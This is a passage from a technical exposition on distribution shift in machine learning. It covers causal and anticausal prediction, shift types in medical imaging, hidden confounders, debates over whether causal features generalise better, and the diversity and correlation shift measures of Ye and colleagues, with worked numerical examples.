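The hospital in the medical example could not tell from the test results alone whether to assume covariate shift or label shift. But its doctors know that the disease causes positive tests, which is a reason to assume label shift. Classifying shifts by cause means using this kind of knowledge to decide what has probably changed and what has stayed the same.

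### Causal graphs

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. The direct causes of a variable are its parents, and a mechanism produces the variable from its parents and some random noise. If the arrows form no loops and the noise terms are independent, the joint distribution is a product with one factor for each mechanism:

$$p(v_1,\dots,v_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(v_i\mid\text{parents of }v_i)$$

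A distribution shift is then a change to one or more of these factors while the rest stay fixed. Unlike a correlation, we can also use an arrow to predict what happens if someone intervenes. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing et al., 2012) gives the example of storks, whose numbers are correlated with human birth rates. A model could use the number of storks to predict births, but breeding more storks would not raise the birth rate.

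### Predicting effects and predicting causes

Schölkopf and colleagues call a prediction task causal if the input causes the label, and anticausal if the label causes the input. Anticausal tasks are common. In handwritten digit recognition, for example, a person's intention to write a 7 produces the image, and the classifier infers the intended digit from the image.

Their main assumption is that the distribution of a cause and the mechanism that turns it into an effect contain no information about each other, so a change in one is no reason to expect a change in the other. For example, different species have different genetic sequences, but their cells probably cut and rejoin copies of those sequences in much the same way. A model that learns this process from one species therefore has some chance of working for another.

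In a causal task, the mechanism is $p(y\mid x)$, so covariate shift is the natural assumption if the inputs change. In an anticausal task, the mechanism is $p(x\mid y)$, so label shift is the natural assumption if the label proportions change. The medical test is anticausal, so if the disease has spread, the hospital should conclude that 50% of its patients are sick, not 25.6%.

But the test itself might have changed. Suppose the prevalence is still 10% and the test still detects 90% of sick people, but a faulty batch of kits gives a positive result to 46% of healthy people. Half of all tests would again be positive, but only 18% of the people with positive tests would be sick. From the causal direction, the hospital knows that the prevalence or the test's behavior could have changed, but not which of them did. Schölkopf and colleagues offer only what they call rough ideas for working this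 out from data.

Some evidence for the independence assumption comes from semi-supervised learning, which adds unlabelled inputs to a labelled training set. The extra inputs improve the estimate of $p(x)$, which should not help in learning $p(y\mid x)$ in a causal task but might in an anticausal one. Schölkopf and colleagues re-analysed published results on 31 regression datasets. Unlabelled data reduced the error on all seven datasets they considered anticausal (p = 0.016, the lowest value possible in this test with seven datasets). It usually made little improvement on the nine causal datasets (p = 0.65). These results are encouraging, but the datasets are few, the researchers judged for themselves which were causal, and none involved a shift.

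### Five types of shift in medical imaging

Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) turned this approach into a practical scheme in *Causality matters in medical imaging*. A developer first asks whether digitally editing the image before it was labelled could have changed the label. If a radiologist outlines a tumour on a scan, editing the scan could change the outline, so the task is causal. If the label for a skin photograph comes from a biopsy, editing the photograph would not change the label, so the task is anticausal. Tasks with labels taken from radiology reports are harder to classify, because the radiologist may also have seen blood tests.

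The scheme also includes a variable that nobody observes directly, the patient's real anatomy $z$. The image $x$ is an imperfect measurement of it. This gives three factors for each direction:

$$\text{causal: }p(z)\,p(x\mid z)\,p(y\mid x)\qquad\text{anticausal: }p(y)\,p(z\mid y)\,p(x\mid z)$$

Each type of shift is a change to one factor.

| Type | Direction | What changes | Clinical case |
|---|---|---|---|
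| Population shift | Causal | $p(z)$ | A model for outlining brain tumours learns from mostly older patients and is then used on younger ones |
| Annotation shift | Causal | $p(y\mid x)$ | Senior radiologists outline the tumours at one hospital and trainees at another |
| Prevalence shift | Anticausal | $p(y)$ | Melanoma is more common among one clinic's patients than another's |
| Manifestation shift | Anticausal | $p(z\mid y)$ | Patients at one hospital seek help later, so the same cancer has produced larger tumours |
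| Acquisition shift | Either | $p(x\mid z)$ | A model trained on scans from a 3-tesla MRI machine receives scans from a 1.5-tesla one |

Population shift and prevalence shift are the easiest to handle. They roughly correspond to covariate shift and label shift, so the weights from the previous section apply. For acquisition shift, developers can align the scans and standardise their brightness, or train a model to make scans from different machines look alike. Castro and colleagues see no general remedy for the other two. Annotation shift may require experts to relabel some of the data, and manifestation shift needs strong assumptions about how the appearance of the disease has changed. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) similarly describes concept shift as the most severe form. Concept shift can follow a change in diagnostic criteria or clinical guidelines.

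Including the anatomy separates cases that look the same in terms of $x$ and $y$ alone. In a biopsy task, a new scanner and a later stage of disease both change $p(x\mid y)$, but only the scanner problem has a standard technical fix. Under the scheme, one physical change can also belong to different classical types, depending on the model's task. A new scanner causes covariate shift for a model that outlines tumours, because radiologists label whatever image they see, but it changes $p(x\mid y)$ for a model that predicts biopsy results.

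The causal direction doesn't always determine which factor stays fixed. In the melanoma data, for example, doctors order a biopsy only if a lesion looks suspicious, so lesions with biopsy labels are not typical of all lesions. Suppose a developer trains a model on them and then applies it to everyone. If doctors choose patients purely by what the image shows, a lesion with a given appearance has the same chance of being cancer in both groups. Then $p(y\mid x)$ is fixed, as in covariate shift, even though the disease causes the appearance, which suggests label shift. Castro and colleagues treat such cases separately, as sample selection bias. If researchers instead select patients by diagnosis alone, $p(x\mid y)$ is fixed. If the selection depends on both the image and the diagnosis, it can create a spurious correlation between them.

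Real hospitals also differ in several ways at once. *Robust and Efficient Medical Imaging with Self-Supervision* (2022) describes a skin-condition classifier trained on images from US clinics and tested on images from Australia and New Zealand. The two collections differed in equipment, patient demographics, disease prevalence and season.

### Hidden confounders

In the cases so far, one mechanism has changed and the developer could in principle observe its effects separately. That isn't possible with a hidden confounder, an unobserved variable that influences both the input and the label. Suppose smoking causes a lung disease in 20% of smokers, and 2% of non-smokers also have the disease. The dataset doesn't record who smokes, but it does record who carries a lighter, which 80% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers do. The table compares a town where half the people smoke with one where a fifth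 do.

| | 50% smoke | 20% smoke |
|---|---|---|
| Carry a lighter, $p(x)$ | 50% | 32% |
| Have the disease, $p(y)$ | 11% | 5.6% |
| Carry a lighter, among the sick, $p(x\mid y)$ | 74.5% | 62.9% |
| Have the disease, among those with a lighter, $p(y\mid x)$ | 16.4% | 11% |

Only the share of smokers differs between the towns, yet all four distributions have changed. This isn't a factorizable joint shift either, because the odds of disease fall by 37% for people with a lighter but by 47% for people without one.

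The reason is visible in a formula that Prashant and colleagues (2025) use in *Scalable Out-of-Distribution Robustness in the Presence of Unobserved Confounders*, written here for a confounder $u$ with a limited number of values:

$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_u p(u\mid x)\,p(y\mid x,u)$$

The mechanism $p(y\mid x,u)$ can stay fixed, but $p(u\mid x)$ depends on how common each value of $u$ is. *Causal Fine-Tuning under Latent Confounded Shift* gives a text example of this, in which a model treats "Amazon" as a sign of a positive review and fails when most reviews from that source become negative.

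Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, argue that hidden confounding is pervasive and explains why ERM performs so well compared with methods designed to find invariant relationships. In their simulation, a hidden variable has a different average in each environment. Within every environment $y$ rises with $x$, but a line fitted to the pooled data slopes downwards, an instance of Simpson's paradox. IRM, VREx (which penalises differences in loss between environments) and Group DRO (which minimises the loss on the worst group) gave similarly wrong results. Adding summary statistics of $x$ for each environment, such as its mean and quantiles, recovered the upward slope. Adding another feature influenced by the hidden variable improved the predictions further. Computing the summary statistics requires a batch of inputs from the new environment, so that remedy is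 closer to domain adaptation than to domain generalisation.

Their theoretical argument uses mutual information $I$, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. If a confounder influences both $x$ and $y$, and either $x$ causes $y$ or $y$ causes $x$, they derive

$$I(y;\hat y)=I(\phi;y\mid E)-I(\phi;y\mid\hat y)$$

where $\hat y$ is the prediction, $\phi$ the model's internal features and $E$ the environment. In words, a prediction is informative to the extent that the features reveal the label within each environment, minus whatever the final prediction fails to use. Reddy and colleagues conclude that models should learn relationships specific to each environment and not only invariant ones.

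This derivation has a gap. The exact formula contains one more term, the label shift $I(y;E)$ minus the concept shift $I(y;E\mid\phi)$. Reddy and colleagues eliminate it with two inequalities that they infer from the causal graph. But the chain rule for mutual information implies that both inequalities can hold only if the two shifts are equal. A hidden confounder doesn't guarantee that they are, so the simulation supports their conclusion better than the proof does.

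They also estimated the shifts in eight real tabular datasets, on topics such as income, food stamps and diabetes, and found that all four distributions changed in every one. The estimates of concept shift are hard to believe, because in seven of the eight datasets they lie between 1.88 and 2.13. A yes-or-no label contains at most one bit of information, so the true value can't exceed 1. Even accurate estimates would not show that a confounder caused the shifts, because several independent changes could produce the same pattern.

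### Do causal features transfer better?

The causal view makes a prediction about which inputs a model should use. If a label's mechanism is the same everywhere, and the dataset includes all of the label's direct causes, then $p(y\mid\text{causes})$ is the same everywhere too. A model that uses only those causes then has the lowest possible worst-case loss:

$$\theta_{\text{causal}}=\arg\min_{\theta}\;\sup_{Q}\;\mathbb{E}_{Q}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big]$$

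Here $\theta$ is the model's parameters, and $Q$ ranges over every distribution that someone could create by setting the features to arbitrary values. Researchers have often taken results like this as a reason for optimism about causal models in new environments.

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested this on 16 classification tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. The data were all tables with interpretable columns, so they could use existing research to group the features. They called a feature "causal" if it almost certainly influences the label and reverse causation is hard to argue. A broader group, "arguably causal", also included features that plausibly influence the label or that both influence it and are influenced by it.

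One task was to predict whether a person has been diagnosed with diabetes, with environments defined by race. Education, former smoking, sex and marital status were causal. Obesity, diet and exercise were only arguably causal, because people with diabetes often change their habits. High blood pressure and heart disease were anticausal, since diabetes raises the risk of both.

For each group of features, Nastl and Hardt trained many kinds of model, including decision-tree ensembles, neural networks and specialised methods for domain generalisation. They tuned each method with 50 trials on data from the training environments and trained about 42,000 models for the main results. The causal features lost everywhere:

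- Models with all features had the best accuracy in both the training and the test environments on all 16 tasks, within the margin of error.
- Arguably causal features did at least as well as the strictly causal ones on all 16 tasks, again within the margin of error.
- The drop in accuracy between environments was significantly smaller with all features than with causal features on seven tasks. The causal features had a smaller drop on only one, hospital mortality, where the model simply predicted the more common outcome.
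- On all five tasks with anticausal features, adding these to the causal ones improved accuracy in the new environment.

IRM and four other methods motivated by causality did no better than standard models trained on the arguably causal features. Algorithms for discovering causes from data seldom found any. One classified the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment, although the causation seems to run the other way.

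Nastl and Hardt could have put some features in the wrong group, so they trained another 468,000 models to check. They removed causal features one at a time, added others to the arguably causal group, and tried 500 random subsets for each task. The only exceptions came from the task of predicting whether students answer a question correctly, where some models did better without the feature for the skill being tested. That feature is clearly a cause of the outcome, so these exceptions don't favour causal models.

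The causal groups were often tiny, which weakens the comparison. For hospital mortality, only 5 of 7,491 features qualified as causal, and on seven tasks the causal models did little more than predict the majority label. But the theory gives no reason to expect good accuracy from a handful of known causes, and a handful may be all a developer has. Nastl and Hardt say their results contradict the idea that the theory's assumptions hold in data like these, not the theory itself.

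### Explanations for the result

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, replied that the benchmark didn't test the causal hypothesis properly. They found that in three tasks where the causal models had done especially badly, many features labelled causal, such as race in the income task, had some of the largest concept shifts, while many of the non-causal features were stable. They infer that Nastl and Hardt either misclassified some features or lacked data on confounders. Both explanations are plausible, but a rule that counts features as causal only if they turn out to be stable would make the hypothesis true almost by definition.

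A third possibility is that the causal mechanisms themselves differ between environments. Nastl and Hardt note, for example, that smaller classes may have improved teaching in Tennessee but improved it much less in California.

To show when causal features do win, Machlanski and colleagues simulated data with one causal feature $x$ and several non-causal features $r$:

$$y=ax+s\,b^{\top}r+\text{noise}$$

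In training, $s$ is 1. The model with all features predicts better if $s$ is still 1 at test, while the causal model predicts better if $s$ is −1, which reverses the non-causal relationship. If the features are independent with mean zero and the training data are plentiful, the extra error is proportional to $(1-s)^2$ for the model with all features and to $s^2$ for the causal model. The causal model therefore has the lower error only if $s$ falls below one half, meaning that the non-causal relationship has lost more than half its strength. Because $r$ appears in the equation that generates $y$, one could also call it a cause with an unstable effect. The simulation therefore shows the value of stable features, whether or not they are causal.

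Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo (2024) give a similar condition for benchmarks in *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*. A dataset is a useful test of causal methods only if its spurious correlations reverse, or become weak enough, in the new environment. Colored MNIST meets this condition by design, but the tabular datasets that Nastl and Hardt used apparently don't.

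Reddy and colleagues attribute the same result to hidden confounding. If the dataset doesn't record a confounder, a non-causal feature can stand in for it, as the lighter does for smoking. The team trained several methods on tasks from the same collection, using the feature groups of Nastl and Hardt. The table shows average accuracy in the new environments. XGBoost, an ensemble of decision trees, and the plain neural network both use ordinary ERM.

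| Method | Causal features | Arguably causal features | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Plain neural network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| Group DRO | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| IRM | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |
| VREx | 56.6% | 63.5% | 63.1% |

The big improvement for most methods comes from adding the arguably causal features, many of which may be real causes. Adding the remaining features helped IRM by 1.9 points and XGBoost by 0.3, and slightly hurt the other three methods. This is weak support for the idea that clearly non-causal features help by standing in for confounders. The low scores of IRM and VREx also call for some caution because they are averages over five random settings without tuning. *When Shifts Happen*, the ICLR 2026 slides by Reddy and colleagues, gives higher accuracies with all features for the plain network (80.9%) and Group DRO (79.6%),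 but IRM is still far behind at 65.5%.

Results on hospital data are similar. *Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care* (2025) presents a theorem that a model restricted to causal variables is optimal in the worst case. In the experiments, a version of the same model that used all variables did even better.

Causal knowledge can still help when a developer has a few labelled examples from the new environment. In *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) give the example of predicting skin cancer in a population with a different range of skin tones. A model can safely use the causes of the disease but not the colour symptoms. Another symptom may or may not have changed, and if it hasn't, a model that leaves it out loses useful information. The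 developer can use the plentiful old data to train one model with this symptom and one without it, then use the new examples to choose between them.

For linear regression, Kostin and colleagues prove that this works if the best model's error on the new population is lower than that of the others by at least roughly

$$\frac{\log(\text{number of candidate models})}{\text{number of labelled examples from the new environment}}$$

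There must also be enough old data to train the candidates well, and the inputs must not have changed too much. If the gap is much smaller than this, no algorithm can reliably match the better model's accuracy. Large changes in the mechanisms tend to produce large gaps, so causal knowledge is most useful when the shift is large.

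## Diversity shift and correlation shift: the definitions of Ye et al.

While the studies in the previous section used causal knowledge to decide which features a model should learn from, Ye and colleagues use it to classify shifts. They assume that the label depends on its causes in the same way in training and at test, so any problem must come from the other features. Such a feature contributes to diversity shift if it occurs in only one of the two environments, and to correlation shift if it occurs in both but goes with different labels in each. The first author of this paper is Nanyang Ye. *Towards a Theoretical Framework of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* is a different paper, a 2021 theory paper by Haotian Ye and colleagues.

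### The model

In the model, two groups of hidden features determine each image $X$. The causal features $Z_1$ also determine the label $Y$, while the non-causal features $Z_2$ do not. The causal graph has arrows from $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ to $X$, and an arrow from $Z_1$ to $Y$. Ye and colleagues give the example of an airplane, which people label "airplane" whatever its colour, whether it is flying or on the ground. A non-causal feature can still be correlated with the label. For example, if most of the airplanes in a collection are white and most of the cars are not, whiteness is a good clue to the label "airplane" in that collection.

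The training environment has probabilities $p$ and the test environment has probabilities $q$. Ye and colleagues make three assumptions about them:

- Both environments have the same labelling rule.
- Every causal feature that occurs in one environment also occurs in the other.
- Each label is equally common in both environments, so there is no label shift.

The assumption about label shift is less restrictive than it sounds, because a developer can first reweight the training examples by label.

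In symbols, every causal feature $z$ in $Z_1$ satisfies both halves of this condition:

$$p(z)\,q(z)\neq 0\quad\text{and}\quad p(y\mid z)=q(y\mid z)\ \text{for every label }y\qquad(1)$$

The product $p(z)\,q(z)$ is above zero only if the feature occurs in both environments. The equation on the right means that the feature predicts each label with the same probability in both. Non-causal features make generalisation hard when they have the opposite property, meaning that at least one half of condition (1) is false:

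$$p(z)\,q(z)=0\quad\text{or}\quad p(y\mid z)\neq q(y\mid z)\ \text{for some label }y\qquad(2)$$

Ye and colleagues then split $Z_2$ into a set $S$ of features that occur in only one environment and a set $T$ of features that occur in both:

$$S=\{z\in Z_2: p(z)\,q(z)=0\},\qquad T=\{z\in Z_2: p(z)\,q(z)\neq 0\}$$

Some non-causal features don't satisfy condition (2). If 90% of the pictures with a blue sky show airplanes in both environments, the sky is a non-causal feature, but its relation to the label is stable. It belongs to $T$ and doesn't contribute to either shift. Low scores on both dimensions therefore don't mean that a model relies on causes. The tabular data of Nastl and Hardt, where non-causal features often improved accuracy in new environments, may contain many such features.

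### The two formulas

Diversity shift is an integral over the features in $S$:

$$D_{\text{div}}(p,q)=\frac{1}{2}\int_S\big|p(z)-q(z)\big|\,dz$$

For features with discrete values, such as colours, the integral is a sum. For every feature in $S$, either $p(z)$ or $q(z)$ is zero, so $|p(z)-q(z)|$ equals the other one. The formula therefore averages the share of training data whose features never occur in the test data and the share of test data whose features never occur in the training data.

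Correlation shift is an integral over $T$:

$$D_{\text{cor}}(p,q)=\frac{1}{2}\int_T\sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\,\sum_{y}\big|p(y\mid z)-q(y\mid z)\big|\,dz$$

The sum over $y$ measures how much the label probabilities for one feature differ between the two environments. It is 0 if the probabilities are the same and 2 if no label has a positive probability in both environments. The square root weights this sum by the geometric mean of the feature's frequencies in the two environments. Ye and colleagues include it so that features that hardly occur in either environment count for little. They acknowledge that other formulas would be viable.

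Both measures lie between 0 and 1. Neither can be negative, because every term is zero or more. Diversity shift can't exceed 1 because it is the average of two shares. For correlation shift, the sum over labels is at most 2, and a geometric mean is never larger than the ordinary average, so

$$D_{\text{cor}}\;\le\;\int_T\sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\,dz\;\le\;\frac{1}{2}\int_T\big[p(z)+q(z)\big]\,dz\;\le\;1$$

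The last integral, with its factor of one half, is the average share of the data whose non-causal features occur in both environments. Diversity shift is the average share whose non-causal features occur in only one. These shares add up to 1, so the two shifts can't sum to more than 1, and correlation shift must be small when diversity shift is large. Ye and colleagues saw this trade-off in Colored MNIST when they varied the amount of blue in each environment and kept the correlation of the digits with red and green fixed.

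### Values worked by hand

Suppose red and green each make up half of both environments, as they very nearly do in Colored MNIST. The weight is then ½ for each colour. With two labels, any rise in the probability of one means an equal fall in the other, so the sum over labels is twice the change in either. Write $\Delta$ for the change in the probability of label 1, given a colour. The formula becomes

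$$D_{\text{cor}}=\frac{1}{2}\Big(\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 2\,|\Delta_{\text{red}}|+\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 2\,|\Delta_{\text{green}}|\Big)=\frac{|\Delta_{\text{red}}|+|\Delta_{\text{green}}|}{2}$$

Suppose red digits have label 1 with probability 0.1 in training and 0.9 at test, and green digits have the reverse. Both probabilities change by 0.8, so the correlation shift is 0.8. Ye and colleagues estimate 0.67 from samples of such data, so their estimation method, described in the next section, gives a somewhat low value here. In the standard Colored MNIST, colour agrees with the label 85% of the time across the two training environments combined and 10% of the time at test, which gives a correlation shift of 0.75. The diversity shift is zero in both cases because both colours occur in both the training and test data.

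PACS is the opposite case. A developer trains on photographs, paintings and cartoons and tests on sketches. If style is the only non-causal feature, all four styles belong to $S$ and $T$ is empty, because no style occurs in both the training and test data. The diversity shift is therefore ½(1 + 1), or 1, and the correlation shift is 0.

A single change can also have both components. Suppose 60% of the training scans come from scanner A and 40% from scanner B, while 40% of the test scans come from scanner B and 60% from a new scanner C. In each environment, half of the patients are sick, but among those scanned on B, 80% are sick in training and 20% at test, perhaps because a hospital moved that machine out of its emergency department. The diversity shift is ½(0.6 + 0.6), or 0.6. The correlation shift is 0.4 × 0.6, or 0.24. It could not have been higher than 0.4, because only 40% of the scans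 in each environment come from the shared scanner.

Diversity shift stays the same if the training and deployment data are swapped. If a model learns from equal numbers of photographs and sketches and then meets only photographs, the diversity shift is ½(0.5 + 0), or 0.25. It is also 0.25 if the model learns from photographs alone and then meets equal numbers of both. This symmetry matters in practice because the model faces something unfamiliar only in the second case.

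New combinations of familiar features also count as diversity shift. The probabilities $p(z)$ have to add up to 1, so each value of $z$ must stand for a complete set of non-causal features, such as "red and thick", rather than a single feature. If the training digits are all either thick and red or thin and green, and the test digits are all either thin and red or thick and green, the diversity shift is 1, even though both colours and both thicknesses appear in the training data.

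A new combination of familiar causal and non-causal features contributes to correlation shift, not diversity shift. Suppose that every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand in training, and that the backgrounds are swapped at test. The training data contain no cows on sand, but they do contain both grass and sand, so the diversity shift is 0 and the correlation shift is 1. Diversity shift therefore measures how many test inputs have new non-causal features, not how many are of a new kind.

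### Shifts with a score of zero

The formulas also imply that some harmful shifts score zero on both dimensions. These implications follow from the definitions, not from experiments.

One such shift is a change in how common a feature is. Suppose night-time photographs make up 1% of the training data and 50% of the test data, and dogs appear in half of the day-time and half of the night-time photographs in both environments. Night occurs in both environments, so it belongs to $T$ and the diversity shift is zero. The label probabilities at night are the same in both, so the correlation shift is zero too. A model trained on so few night-time photographs may still do badly on half of the test data. Wiles and colleagues treat this as a separate type, low-data drift. Ye and colleagues describe the three types in that study as "very similar" to their own two, but low-data drift has no counterpart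 in their formulas.

Diversity shift also jumps when a feature goes from very rare to absent. It would be 0.25 if the training data contained no night-time photographs, but 0 if one training photograph in a million were taken at night, although the model would be hardly any better prepared. The problem is worse for continuous features such as image brightness. If brightness follows a normal distribution in both environments, every level has some density in both, so the diversity shift is zero however far apart the averages are. Any estimate from data therefore needs a threshold below which a density counts as zero.

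In a related effect, the weight in the correlation formula limits how much a feature that is rare in training can add to the correlation shift, even if it is common in the test data. For a feature that occurs in 1% of the training images and 50% of the test images, the weight is $\sqrt{0.01\times 0.5}$, or about 0.07. That feature could add no more than 0.07 to the correlation shift, even if all its labels were reversed.

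The two measures do not capture label shift, because reweighting removes it. If a disease becomes more common and nothing else about sick or healthy people changes, reweighting makes the training and test distributions identical, so both measures are zero.

Reweighting can, however, introduce a correlation shift. Suppose that in both environments foxes appear in 80% of night-time photographs and 20% of daytime ones, and dogs appear in the rest. Only the share of night-time photographs changes, from 10% in training to 50% in deployment. The share of foxes then rises from 26% to 50%, so the developer has to give the training foxes more weight. After reweighting, foxes make up 92% of the training photographs at night and 42% by day. The correlation shift is now 0.17, even though the link between time of day and animal was the same in both environments before reweighting.

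The scheme also excludes changes to the labelling rule. Suppose, as an extreme case, that digits 0 to 4 have label 0 and the other digits have label 1 in training, that these labels are swapped at test, and that colour is unrelated to both digit and label. A model that learned the training rule perfectly would misclassify every test image. But the correlation shift is zero, because half of the red digits and half of the green ones have label 1 in both environments. The annotation shift of Castro and colleagues, in which trainees outline tumours differently from senior radiologists, is a milder example.

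Finally, condition (1) rules out new causal features. If the test images include a kind of airplane whose shape never occurs in training, the assumption that both environments share all causal features is false. Both integrals cover only $Z_2$, so the new shape doesn't add to the diversity shift.

### The revised formula

Ye and colleagues have since changed the definition of correlation shift. They did so in *OoDBench+*, an extended version of the paper that appeared in *IEEE Transactions on Pattern Analysis and Machine Intelligence* in March 2026. According to the documentation that Ye and colleagues provide with their code, the two shifts now add up to the squared Hellinger distance between the two joint distributions of label and non-causal features:

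$$D_{\text{div}}+D_{\text{cor}}^{\text{new}}=\frac{1}{2}\int\sum_y\Big(\sqrt{p(y,z)}-\sqrt{q(y,z)}\Big)^2dz$$

For features in $S$, one of the two square roots is always zero, and this part of the integral equals the old diversity shift. The new correlation shift must therefore be the part that covers $T$. The table compares the two versions on the examples above.

| Change from training to test | Diversity shift | Correlation shift, 2022 | Correlation shift, revised |
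|---|---|---|---|
| Label 1 goes from 10% to 90% of red digits, and the reverse for green | 0 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Cows move from grass to sand, camels from sand to grass | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Photographs, paintings and cartoons give way to sketches | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Scanners A and B give way to B and C | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| Photographs and sketches give way to photographs alone | 0.25 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Night-time photographs go from 1% to 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.23 |
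| All labels change places, with colour irrelevant | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The revision closes the largest gap, since the change in night-time photographs now scores 0.23. The case in which all labels change places still scores zero, because the joint distribution of label and colour is the same before and after. The revision also makes the name "correlation shift" less apt, because no correlation changes in the night-time example. The same pair of datasets can have very different scores under different formulas, so readers who compare correlation shifts across papers need to know which formula each paper uses.

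### Correlation shift and concept shift

In the model of Ye et al., a correlation shift changes $p(y\mid z)$, where $z$ is a non-causal feature considered on its own. It doesn't change $p(y\mid x)$, because both environments share the labelling rule $f$, which takes the whole image $x$ as its input. The distinction between diversity shift and correlation shift is therefore not the same as the distinction between a change in $p(x)$ and a change in $p(y\mid x)$.

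Federici, Tomioka and Forré (2021), in *An Information-theoretic Approach to Distribution Shifts*, give a way to make this precise. Let $t$ record whether an example belongs to the training data or the test data. The mutual information between $t$ and the example measures how much the two distributions differ, and it splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{I(x,y;t)}_{\text{distribution shift}}=\underbrace{I(x;t)}_{\text{covariate shift}}+\underbrace{I(y;t\mid x)}_{\text{concept shift}}$$

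The split depends on what $x$ includes. Suppose cows and camels are equally common, and 90% of cows and 10% of camels appear on grass in training, but these percentages are swapped at test. If there are as many training pictures as test pictures, the values in bits are as follows.

| What the model uses as input | Covariate shift | Concept shift |
|---|---|---|
| The whole picture | 0.53 | 0 |
| The background only | 0 | 0.53 |
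| The animal only | 0 | 0 |

A picture of a cow on grass shows a cow in both environments, so there is no concept shift for the whole picture. Such pictures fall from 45% of the data to 5%, which is a covariate shift. For a model that uses only the background, the same 0.53 bits are entirely concept shift, because grass used to indicate a cow and now indicates a camel. Federici and colleagues use the term "latent concept shift" for the concept shift that remains after a model has reduced its input to internal features. The correlation shift of Ye and colleagues measures something similar for a model that has kept only the non-causal features.

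The difference affects what a developer can hope for. A flexible model that uses the whole picture could, with enough training data, learn to recognise the animal and be right in both environments. A model restricted to the background can't. Federici and colleagues prove that a model's training and test errors, measured by how far its predicted probabilities are from the true ones, must together be at least

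$$\frac{I(y;t\mid x)}{1-\alpha}$$

where $\alpha$ is the smaller of the two environments' shares of the data. In this example $\alpha$ is one half, so the errors of a background-only model add up to at least 1.06 bits.

Colored MNIST, the usual example of correlation shift, doesn't quite fit the model. In the causal graph of Ye and colleagues, $Z_1$ alone determines the label, but in Colored MNIST colour follows the final, noisy label and so carries information about it that the digit's shape lacks. Condition (1) still holds, because shape predicts the label correctly 75% of the time in every environment. Colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in one training environment and 10% of the time in the test environment. For the whole image, however, the shift between these two environments consists of 0.12 bits of covariate shift and 0.41 bits of concept shift. More data of the same kind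 would not help ERM here, because the best predictor in the training environments relies on colour, whereas more data could solve the problem in the example with cows and camels.

### Diversity shift and covariate shift

Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GA2Ms*, take the two types of shift from *OoDBench+* and describe diversity shift as a generalisation of covariate shift. But some covariate shifts aren't diversity shifts. The night-time photographs are a covariate shift, because $p(x)$ changes and $p(y\mid x)$ doesn't, yet their diversity shift is zero. The claim also fails under the revised formula, which counts this change as correlation shift.

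Under a shared labelling rule, diversity shift is instead a special case of covariate shift, because it doesn't change $p(y\mid x)$. In this special case, some non-causal features occur in only one environment. Dimitriadis and colleagues may have meant that diversity shift covers cases without overlapping supports, where importance weighting fails. That is true, but the usual definition of covariate shift doesn't require overlap either.

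Ye et al. also call correlation shift a latent shift, because a hidden variable may influence both the label and the spurious feature, as smoking influences both lung disease and carrying a lighter. A hidden variable is one possible source of correlation shift, but their definition doesn't require one. In Colored MNIST, no hidden variable links colour to the label, because the colour is a noisy copy of the label.

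The experiments of Dimitriadis and colleagues depart from the 2022 definition in another way. They used a search algorithm on tables of numerical data to find a connected region that was hard to predict from the rest, and held that region out as the test set. In their illustration, the label equals $\cos(X_1)\cos(X_2)$ and a patch of the plane is missing from the training data. Because $X_1$ and $X_2$ cause the label, the training data lack certain combinations of causal features, which violates condition (1). One of the real datasets is similar, with the strength of concrete as the label and its ingredients among the inputs.

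On 22 datasets, they compared a model built from smooth curves with LightGBM, a popular method based on decision trees. They measured performance by $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average. When the test data came from the missing regions, the smooth model's $R^2$ fell by 0.25 less than LightGBM's on average (p = 0.006), although two datasets account for more than half of that advantage. This is evidence that smoothness helps a model extend a labelling rule to new values of the causes. Smoothness may not help in the framework of Ye and colleagues, where the training data already contain every causal feature and the difficulty is applying a familiar rule when the style or background is new.

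## Measuring the two shifts in real datasets

The formulas for diversity shift and correlation shift are integrals over non-causal features. For real photographs, neither these features nor their probabilities are known, so Ye and colleagues train a neural network to find the features. If a network can predict which environment a picture came from, its internal features must contain at least some of the differences between the environments.

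### Finding the features that differ

The network consists of a feature extractor $g$, which reduces each image $x$ to eight numbers, $z=g(x)$, and a classifier $h$, which predicts from these numbers and the image's label whether the image came from the training data or the test data. The extractor is a small fully connected network for Colored MNIST and a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet for the other datasets. Training lasts 2,000 steps. Each batch contains 32 images per environment, with every label equally common, which removes any label shift. Ye and colleagues keep the version of the network that best identifies the environment of held-out images, and discard $h$.

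Colored MNIST shows why the classifier needs the label. In a version with one training environment, colour disagrees with the label for 10% of the digits in training and 90% in the test environment. Half of the digits are red in both, so colour alone doesn't help identify the environment. A network that is also given the label can predict "training" whenever colour and label agree and "test" otherwise, and it will be right 90% of the time. Without the label, it could only compare the colour with the label suggested by the digit's shape. That suggested label is wrong for a quarter of the digits, so the network's accuracy could not exceed 70%.

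Theorem 1 in the paper concerns the best accuracy that such a network can reach. With equal numbers of examples from the two environments, the limit is

$$\frac{1}{2}\int\max\{p(x),\,q(x)\}\,dx$$

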